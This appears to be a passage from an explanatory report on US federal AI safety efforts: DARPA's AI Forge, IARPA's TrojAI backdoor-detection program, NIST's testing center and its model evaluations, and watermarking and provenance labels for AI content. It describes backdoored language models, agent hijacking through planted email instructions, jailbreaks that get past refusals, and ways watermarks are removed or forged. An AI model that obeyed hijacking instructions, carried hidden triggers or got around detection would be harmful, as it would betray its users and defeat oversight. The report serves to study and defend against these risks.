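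Universities compete for 12-month AI Forge awards. In its request for information, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, with projects costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which operates the program's website. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million, less than NSF had planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

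Interest from universities was strong. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information. But in late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first call for proposals has closed, and organizers expect to issue new calls about every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a later version of the website, adds AI assurance as a fourth research area.

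AI Forge may also give university researchers more access to the most capable models. Marge lists computing power and credits for using those models among the program's resources. But credits normally only let a researcher send questions to a model, and much interpretability research requires access to its weights. The companies also helped draw up the challenges, which probably makes the research more relevant but less independent of AI developers.

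Some federally funded safety research is outside AI Forge. In August 2026, the Energy Department was funding research on protecting the AI that helps run the power grid, according to the University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026).

### From a call for proposals to a published result

TrojAI's record covers a publicly funded program from beginning to end. The table lists the program's dates beside AI releases from the same years.

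| Date | TrojAI | AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | IARPA briefs possible applicants | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| May 2019 | IARPA publishes the call for proposals | |
| June 2020 | First test round, on image classifiers | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Test round on object detectors | Meta releases LLaMA |
| April 2024 | First test round on large language models | |
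| September 2024 | | OpenAI releases o1, a reasoning model |
| January 2026 | Final report | |

Purdue's team took part from the first round, where it scored 0.91 about 13 months after the call for proposals. The team couldn't enter BAIT in a round on large language models until almost five years after the call, and the final report came out nearly two years after that. Part of the delay was outside the program's control, because the testers needed a capable language model whose weights they could alter, and LLaMA was one of the first. But building a test round around LLaMA took another 14 months. For comparison, Marge lists seven notable AI releases between January 2025 and February 2026, or one every two months.

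NSF was quicker to fund research. It made its first awards for work on safe learning-enabled systems eight months after calling for proposals, but the projects could then run for three or four years.

### Do public programs study yesterday's systems?

Critics say that agencies always study systems that industry has left behind. TrojAI provides considerable evidence for this. Large language models made up 1 percent of the models its testers built, and the largest had 9 billion adjustable weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that models are growing faster than defenses are improving. The subjects they leave for future research include reasoning models and AI agents, which now do much of the work people give to AI.

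Defenders of public research reply that methods remain useful after the models they were developed on become outdated. The idea behind trigger inversion came from work on image classifiers, and Purdue's researchers adapted it for language models. TrojAI's test models remain available to anyone with a new detector, and its blind testing procedure would work as well on a model from 2026 as on one from 2020. AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* reported the program manager's view that TrojAI was already influencing related research before it ended, although a manager has an interest in saying so.

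These programs also train people. A student who joined the Purdue team for the first image round could have been working on language models by the time she finished her doctorate. There are no published figures on how many TrojAI or NSF researchers stayed in AI safety, so the size of this benefit is hard to judge.

The critics are mostly right about finished tools, since a detector tuned to one type of model loses much of its value when the industry switches to another. Their case against research on measurement and testing is weaker. GARD's testbed and TrojAI's procedures were useful even where the defenses performed poorly, because they showed which ones did not work.

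DARPA has accepted part of the criticism. Marge contrasts "multi-year, rigid government procurement" with AI companies' rapid releases and presents AI Forge's six-month cycles as the remedy. Shorter projects should stay closer to current models, but they are not well suited to the aim of training people. A doctorate takes about five years and an AI Forge award lasts one, so a student whose team does not win again will need other funding long before graduating.

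## What does the federal AI testing center do?

The federal testing center gives AI models sets of tasks to find out what they can do, how easily people can misuse them and how they compare with rival models. It is a small office of NIST, and it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compared the center's work with car crash tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs crash tests, publishes its results and sets national safety standards, but the testing center sets no binding standards and had stopped publishing its results by November 2026.

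### Three names since 2023

The Commerce Department set up the center as the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden's executive order on AI. Its staff worked to define the risks of AI systems and advised developers on reducing them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it, though no law required them to.

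The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, presented the new version as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick wanted the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told it to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. The center stayed inside NIST and became companies' main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CIO Dive quoted him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

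Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) describes the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbies for the center's funding and so had a reason to stress continuity. The center's later work partly supports both views. Its staff kept testing models for security weaknesses, but they also began to measure how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, after the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed them to evaluate leading Chinese models.

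The center's third name, in use by October 2026, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It follows Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence" and seems to change the wording more than the mission. The center's work had already grown to include a part in the classified framework for testing leading models before release under Executive Order 14409.

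### How the center tests a model

Testers first need access to the model. They can download it and run it themselves if its developer has published the weights, but otherwise they need the developer's consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the institute test their major new models before and after release.

A badly configured model can score far below its real ability, so the testers check their setup before drawing conclusions. When they evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, they ran it on rented Nvidia chips with the developer's recommended settings. They then repeated a science test whose results DeepSeek had published, and their score matched DeepSeek's.

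The tasks depend on the risk or ability in question:

- For hacking skill, the center uses 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. In this kind of challenge, the model has to exploit a deliberate flaw in a program to find a hidden piece of text.
- For hijacking, testers see whether an AI agent that is working for one person will obey malicious instructions from someone else. An agent sorting a user's email might, for example, open a message telling it to send out the user's passwords.
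- For jailbreaking, they make an openly harmful request and use a known trick to get past the model's refusal.
- For political bias, they ask questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has a set position and count how many of its talking points appear in the answers. Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, as CAISI found.

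The center's remit also covers biological and chemical weapons, but the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro has no score for them. Keeping such results private makes sense because an attacker could use a public ranking to choose a model.

The testers give the same tasks to several American models. They limit how much text each model may process per task, since a model that can process more text usually solves more problems. For tasks that require many steps, they use Inspect, free software from the center's British counterpart that lets a model run commands and react to the results.

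### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
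| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
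| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| **Combined capability score** | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

The combined score comes from a method that examiners developed to compare students. It assigns each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. The center's statisticians find the values of capability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. They then scale the scores so that every 200 points triples a model's odds of success. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would have about a 75 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek and would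 have about a 93 percent chance.

To convert the score into a lag in months, the center plotted 35 models by release date and drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own report had suggested a much smaller gap. On benchmarks the company chose, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, so its staff could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Two of the nine were not public, which made it harder for developers to train models on the answers.

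The center also compared DeepSeek's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The comparison counted only tasks that both models solved and used the developers' advertised prices.

The eight-month lag depends on which fields the center chose to test. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, but it was far behind on hacking, program translation and abstract puzzles. The hacking score is partly an estimate, because DeepSeek attempted only some of the challenges and the center worked out the rest statistically. When the results came out, the center had not yet published a full description of PortBench, its own private test. Keeping a test private makes cheating harder, but outside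 researchers cannot check the score themselves.

The evaluation measured ability and cost, and had little to do with safety in the usual sense. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had earlier covered security as well. For that evaluation, in September 2025, the center compared three older DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreaking trick, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

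Those differences are large, and they matter to a company choosing a model for an email agent. But they describe the models as DeepSeek released them. A business running an open-weight model can add its own filters, and the scores don't measure how well the filtered product would resist attack.

Political statements about the 2025 evaluation also made it less persuasive. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A foreign government might reasonably wonder whether the center would have published a result that favored a Chinese model. The 2026 evaluation is some evidence that it would. In 2025 the center found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, but seven months later it reported that DeepSeek was usually cheaper.

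### NIST's new evaluation platform

In July 2026 NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas on data not available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This is probably the same program as the "sequestered testbed environment" NIST has announced for researchers. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs that testbed, so the platform appears to be separate from the testing center.

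Sequestered data is data that the testers keep private. Questions from a public benchmark often end up on websites that developers later use for training, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. NIST also sequestered test data in the TrojAI program. The platform could make such testing available to more researchers, although they would depend on NIST to choose good questions and replace them before they leak.

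### Budget and staff

Reports on the fiscal 2026 budget often list $55 million for AI at NIST, including $10 million for the center. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) used both figures in a letter, also signed by 25 other organizations, asking Congress for more funding. The letter omits the qualifiers in the explanatory statement for the enacted law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for the center. NIST could therefore give the center less than $10 million without departing from the statement.

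The sums are in the statement rather than the law itself, so they do not bind NIST as a statute would. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect as one from a House and Senate conference committee.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the center's existing budget at $11 million. The $1 million above the center's original $10 million is probably an inflation adjustment, because NIST added $947,000 to its AI budget for rising costs, and adding that sum and the requested increase to $10 million gives exactly the $27 million total. Britain spends about eight times the American center's $10 million on its counterpart each year, according to the Associated Press.

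The budget does not list the center's staff separately. The figures below cover all AI work at NIST, including standards and measurement research outside the center.

| All AI work at NIST | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, millions of dollars | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Authorized positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Staff, in full-time equivalents | 67 | 82 | 111 |

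The government-wide research tables give a slightly higher 2025 figure of $55.5 million, perhaps because they include AI work in other NIST programs. NIST committed only $38.2 million of its 2025 AI money that year. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, which suggests it was carrying money over.

The request would pay for 34 new positions, including five AI evaluation scientists and two "senior cyber offense" specialists. The highest listed salary is $169,279. With the increase, NIST planned to publish eight evaluations of leading models in fiscal 2027, instead of four, and 12 a year by 2029.

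The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) allows the center up to $15 million, less than NIST had requested. Part of that would have to fund grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location, so not all of the increase would go to testing models.

### Who directs the center?

The center has had trouble keeping a director. Officials hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since also served as acting director. The Senate confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, to the NIST post in May, as the House Science Committee noted.

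Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized an October report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce official told the site that about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Under the new plan, three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

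Explaining the administration's reasoning, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports.

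Critics worry that the White House could alter or hold back findings to please technology companies. Others think a center closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence inside the government while the public learns less about its work.

The administration's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Testing models before release involves security agencies as well as the Commerce Department, and a small office inside NIST may struggle to get quick decisions from all of them. But poor coordination does not explain why the center stopped publishing. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. In a general statement, it pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

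The center's independence always relied more on custom than on law. Its parent agency, NIST, is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, and Secretary Howard Lutnick could change the center's name and priorities with a press statement. NIST's reputation for careful measurement gave the center some protection, but that reputation depends on other people being able to see the results.

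### What would the House bill change?

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would establish the center in law. It would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, and the committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026.

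The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year. He also tried to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favored a higher sum but did not want the funding question to delay the bill.

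A statute would prevent a future secretary from closing the center, or moving it from NIST to another department, without going back to Congress. The bill would also make evaluating AI's risks to national and economic security a legal duty, so officials could not drop that work.

Even with a legal basis, the center's funding would remain uncertain, because Congress would still have to appropriate it. A legal basis alone also would not make the center independent of the White House. Agencies often lend staff to the White House, and a president can usually dismiss the head of an office like this one unless Congress restricts that power.

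The law would need to protect publication of the center's results separately. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists the bill's main provisions as evaluating security risks, working voluntarily with industry and keeping NIST out of regulation, but does not list a duty to publish results. If members of Congress want to see the evaluations, setting a deadline for publishing them, with an exception for classified findings, would help more than changing the center's legal status.

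The bill would also bar the center from making or enforcing rules. Supporters of such limits argue that companies share more with testers who cannot punish them. But a company could refuse a test, or release a model that had done badly on one, without breaking this law.

Obernolte has also drafted a broader bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would give the center a legal basis and preempt many state AI laws. This would tie a proposal with unanimous committee support to a much more contested one. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

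## How do labels on AI-generated content work?

Companies can label AI-generated content in three ways: with a notice that people see or hear, a signed record attached to the file, or a watermark hidden in the content. Signed records hold the most information but are easily lost, while watermarks hold less but survive more handling. When a file has no label, detection software can only estimate from its appearance or wording whether AI made it.

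The main federal guide to these methods is NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a technical review also known as AI 100-4. It covers pictures, sound, video and text that algorithms have generated or "significantly altered", so a heavily retouched photograph can count. NIST found that none of the methods is a complete solution and that researchers had not yet fully examined how well many of them work. The review imposes no duties on companies, unlike laws such as California's AI Transparency Act.

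To compare the labelling methods, suppose someone asks a chatbot for a photograph of a flooded subway station and posts the result on social media during a real storm.

### Visible labels

An AI-generated picture of a flood could have a small logo in its corner, or the website showing it could print "made with AI" beneath it. The logo is part of the picture and stays with it unless someone crops off the corner, perhaps by accident. The text is part of the web page, so if a reader saves the picture and sends it to a friend, the friend won't see it.

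Some AI companies let users decide whether to include a visible label. In August 2026, Google decided to let people remove the visible mark from its AI content, though the invisible one stays (Bonk, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, 2026). OpenAI says users can get a visible mark on an image by asking for one in the prompt, but someone who wants the image to look real has no reason to ask.

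### Signed records

Information about where a file came from and how people changed it is called provenance data. The main standard for attaching it to media files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. Users see the result as Content Credentials, which is also the title of the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026). For the flood picture, the process would go like this:

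1. The image generator writes a short record of the picture's origin, such as the fact that AI made it, the name of the product and the time.
2. The generator calculates a hash of the picture, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash. The generator puts the hash in the record, which ties the record to this exact picture.
3. The generator signs the record with the company's secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it.
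4. The generator attaches the signed record to the file.
5. When someone opens the picture, a program that reads Content Credentials checks the signature, the time stamp and whether the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. It then calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record.

If someone has since painted a boat into the station, the two hashes differ and the check fails. An editing program that follows the standard avoids this by adding a new signed record that refers to the old one, so a viewer can trace the picture's history. C2PA recommends making new records only at significant moments, such as when a user exports a finished picture, partly because a long chain of records is harder to check.

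A valid signature shows who vouches for the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. NIST gives the example of a camera that signs a photograph after its built-in AI has modified it. The C2PA standard bases trust on the signer's identity, so a record signed by an unknown company may pass every mathematical check and still give little reason to trust it.

The larger weakness is that the record can disappear. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the causes. A screenshot of the flood picture is a new file that contains the image but no record. Some websites also delete attached data because it can reveal where a person took a photograph. Plain text has the same problem. When someone copies a paragraph from a document into an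 email, the copy normally lacks any data attached to the original.

The standard is therefore much better at detecting changes to a record than its removal. A picture with an altered record fails the check, but a picture whose record has been removed looks like the billions of files that never had one.

A viewer's program can sometimes recover a lost record if a company has saved a copy in an online database and the program knows where to look. It can search using a perceptual hash, a looser kind of fingerprint that stays similar when someone crops or compresses the picture, or using an identification number hidden in the picture as a watermark.

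### The arithmetic of a text watermark

A watermark is a signal embedded in the pixels, sound or words themselves, so there is no separate record to lose. Text watermarks are the easiest to understand because detecting them means counting words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known scheme in 2023, and *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) summarizes its mathematics.

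A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). Often several words would do. After "the meeting was", a model might choose "long", "dull" or "tedious". The scheme uses that freedom as follows:

1. Before each choice, the software combines the previous few words with a secret key and uses the result to divide the model's whole vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
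2. It slightly raises the chance of every green word. The model can still choose a red word, and will do so when only a red word fits.
3. For the next word, the software makes a new division, so "dull" may be green in one sentence and red in another.
4. Later, someone with the key recreates each division and counts how many of the words in a passage are green.

A reader sees nothing unusual, because no word is green everywhere. But a person who writes without the key will hit the green list only as often as chance allows. If the green list contains a share g of the vocabulary, a passage of T words should have about gT green words. The tester compares the actual number of green words, k, with that expectation:

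z = (k − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value.

Take a passage of 200 words and a green list with a quarter of the vocabulary. Chance alone would produce about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. Suppose the tester finds 90:

z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5

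Using the usual bell curve as an approximation, an unmarked passage would score this high about once in 30 billion tries. If each word independently has a one in four chance of being green, the exact figure is about once in 1.5 billion, which is still too rare for luck to be a sensible explanation.

The gap between those two figures matters more when a tester sets a lower threshold. In experiments, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test produced more false alarms than the theory predicted. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the problem to how the green list is generated in the original scheme, and describes a different design that allows an exact test.

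The evidence is much weaker in a short passage. A 20-word passage with the same proportion of green words would contain 9 against an expected 5, for a z of only about 2.1. Roughly one in 25 unmarked passages of that length would score at least that high. A teacher who treated that score as proof would wrongly accuse about 40 of every 1,000 students who wrote their own answers.

Predictable text is also hard to mark. After "the capital of France is", the next word has to be "Paris", whatever its color. Factual answers and computer code therefore contain less of the signal than essays do.

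### Text marks in commercial chatbots

Anthropic announced a text watermark for its Claude models in August 2026, mainly to comply with European Union law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text puts candidate words through a kind of tournament instead of using a green list. The key and the preceding words influence which word wins. As in the green-list scheme, the tester looks for a pattern of choices that would be very unlikely without the key.

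According to NIST, some versions of text watermarking may make the writing worse because they push a model away from the words it would otherwise use. Google DeepMind tested this by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unwatermarked answers. It found no statistically significant difference.

Anthropic has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe, so it uses the mark worldwide, and Americans get marked text because of a European law. OpenAI's approach is narrower. In October 2026 it offered text marks as an option to software developers and planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

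Neither company can tell from a mark how much of a text AI wrote. Claude's key can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If Claude corrects only the commas in a student's essay, there may be too few changes for the test to find anything.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

Marks in images and audio rely on the same kind of statistical test. In a simplified version, software uses a secret key to choose 1,000 spots in the flood picture and makes each one very slightly lighter or darker, following a secret pattern. In an unmarked picture, about 500 spots would match the pattern by chance. If 600 match, the same formula with g = 0.5 gives a z of about 6.3, which is strong evidence of a mark. Saving the picture at low quality disturbs many of the spots. If only 530 still match, z drops to 1.9 and a careful tester can no longer be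 confident that the picture is marked.

Commercial systems are more elaborate. Some change the balance of frequencies in a picture or recording, much as JPEG compression does. Others, including Google's SynthID for images, train one AI system to add the mark and another to detect it. These marks extend through the whole file, so cropping out a corner of a picture does not destroy them. The detector still calculates how well the file fits a pattern and compares the result with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more damaged marks but also causes more false alarms.

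A stronger hidden signal survives more changes to a picture but is more likely to spoil it. A mark can also hold extra data, such as an identification number, but that leaves less room for the repetition that protects the signal. Extra data also raises a privacy concern, because users may not know what a hidden mark reveals about them. Anthropic says its text mark does not identify any person, organization or conversation.

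### Who can check for a watermark?

Anyone checking content for a mark generally needs the right key or detector, and most companies keep theirs private. According to NIST, people can use a public detector to practice forging or avoiding marks, but keeping it private means everyone else must rely on the company's answer.

Google opened a website in early October 2026 where anyone who signs in can check a picture, video or sound file for SynthID marks. The site recognizes only marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). The terms bar bulk checking by software, so a newsroom could check the flood picture there but not its whole archive.

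People check only a small share of marked content. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and that people run about a million checks a day across Google's products. At that rate, a year of checks would cover less than 0.4 percent of those files, even if nobody checked the same one twice.

Outsiders have fewer ways to check text. Stellman noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that in late November most people still could not test for Claude's mark. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its text detector first. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

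Outsiders also find it hard to confirm that a company marks its text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do so for Claude without the key. He had the model copy a string of digits and then choose one of four words, thousands of times, to see whether the digits influenced the choice in a consistent way. A published test found no sign of a mark in ten setups on Claude Fable, which Anthropic says is marked, although the same test worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had marked for comparison.

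A redesigned test was inconclusive. It found a strong effect in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked, but an unmarked model from another company showed an effect of about the same size. Fable had also refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals were unevenly spread, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. An inspector who had run only the first ten tests might have wrongly accused Anthropic of not marking its text.

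### How well do watermarks survive?

The best published figures for images come from an October 2025 Google DeepMind paper, which tested a version of SynthID made for partner companies on altered pictures. Rijo reported that even under the worst alterations tested, the detector found 99.72 percent of marks while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures. The next best method found 83.37 percent. These are the developer's own results, and they may not hold for the public website, which publishes no accuracy figures.

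Text marks are much more fragile. Rijo reports OpenAI's figures for passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), with the detector set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked passages. The detector caught about 80 percent of unedited marked passages, but only 17 percent after a quarter of the words had changed. A student rewording a short AI-written answer could easily change that many. Marks in longer texts are easier to detect after rewording. NIST cites research in which rewording passages of more than about 400 words reduced detection only slightly.

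Determined users can remove most kinds of mark, including most current watermarks. Researchers have also forged watermarks in experiments, so someone might put a false mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it.

Even when a mark survives, the tool that reads it can also produce confusing results. In January, The Intercept (2026) used Google's Gemini chatbot to check a doctored photograph of a crying person for SynthID and got inconsistent answers. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) later found that Gemini could mix up the results for different images within one chat. Google said in July that it had fixed the problem, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this. Neither case shows that the watermark itself failed, but a user who asked only once could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

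### Do large platforms show the labels?

Even a mark that survives an upload is of little use to most viewers unless the platform reads it and displays a label. In early 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, tested whether platforms do this. It made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

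| Platform | Share of AI posts labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67 percent |
| Pinterest | 67 percent |
| YouTube | about 50 percent |
| TikTok | about 33 percent |
| Instagram | 14 percent (15 of 105 images) |

The results depended on the AI tool, the platform and the device used for the upload, so posting the flood picture from a phone might give a different result from posting it from a laptop. A different mix of AI tools could also have produced quite different percentages.

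Platforms failed to label some AI-made pictures because they did not read the metadata. Meta's AI tool records in an older type of metadata field that AI made the picture, and does not seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognized some of these pictures. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they don't check that field, according to IPTC, the press industry's standards body. Checking one more field should be fairly easy. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

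Platforms have become somewhat better at labeling AI content. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. By March 2026, every platform except Instagram was labeling a larger share of it. In a smaller 2025 test, archived in the AI Incident Database, Washington Post reporters posted one AI-generated video on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that AI had made it, in a notice that was easy to miss.

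These audits used files from well-known AI tools, and the testers did not try to disguise them, so the results probably show how labeling works under good conditions. A platform that labels half of such files will presumably label a smaller share of those posted by people who want to deceive.

The companies' own detection tools have gaps too. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies with AI products, most of them makers of images, video or audio. The testers could not find a dedicated public detector from seven of the companies, even though new laws in California and Europe called for one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all the test images from the company's own generator.

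### Detectors that guess from the content

Some detectors, including those from DARPA's SemaFor program, don't need a mark. They look for signs that AI tends to leave, such as odd shadows in a picture or overused phrases in a text. This is harder than testing for a watermark, which is a signal added on purpose, because the detector has to distinguish these signs from patterns in the work of millions of people and cameras.

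Detection tools often do well on material like their training data and poorly on anything else, as Google DeepMind (2024) observed when it introduced its own text watermark. Google had some interest in saying so because it was promoting an alternative, but independent tests support this claim. In June 2026, for example, Indicator found that Pangram, a commercial text detector, often misjudged AI-written poetry.

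Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead when most of what it checks is genuine. Suppose a news agency receives 10,000 images, of which 10 percent are AI-made. Its detector catches 90 percent of the AI-made images and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 1,350 images in total, and 450 of them, or one in three, would be genuine.

| | AI-made | Not AI-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
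| Flagged | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **9,000** | **10,000** |

Only 900 of the 1,350 flags are correct, so a flagged image has a one in three chance of being genuine. Genuine images outnumber AI images nine to one, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. If only 1 percent of the images were AI-made, the same detector would flag 585 images, and only 90 of those flags, or 15 percent, would be correct. In both cases, a seller could truthfully advertise that the tool catches 90 percent of fakes.

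A watermark test with the accuracy that Google DeepMind reported would do far better on the same 10,000 images, as long as every AI image carried the mark. It would find 997 of the 1,000 AI images and wrongly flag 9 others, so about 99 percent of its flags would be correct. But if only 400 of the AI images came from companies that use the mark, the test would find 399 and miss the other 601. Its flags would still be reliable, but the lack of a flag would not be good evidence that an image wasn't AI-generated.

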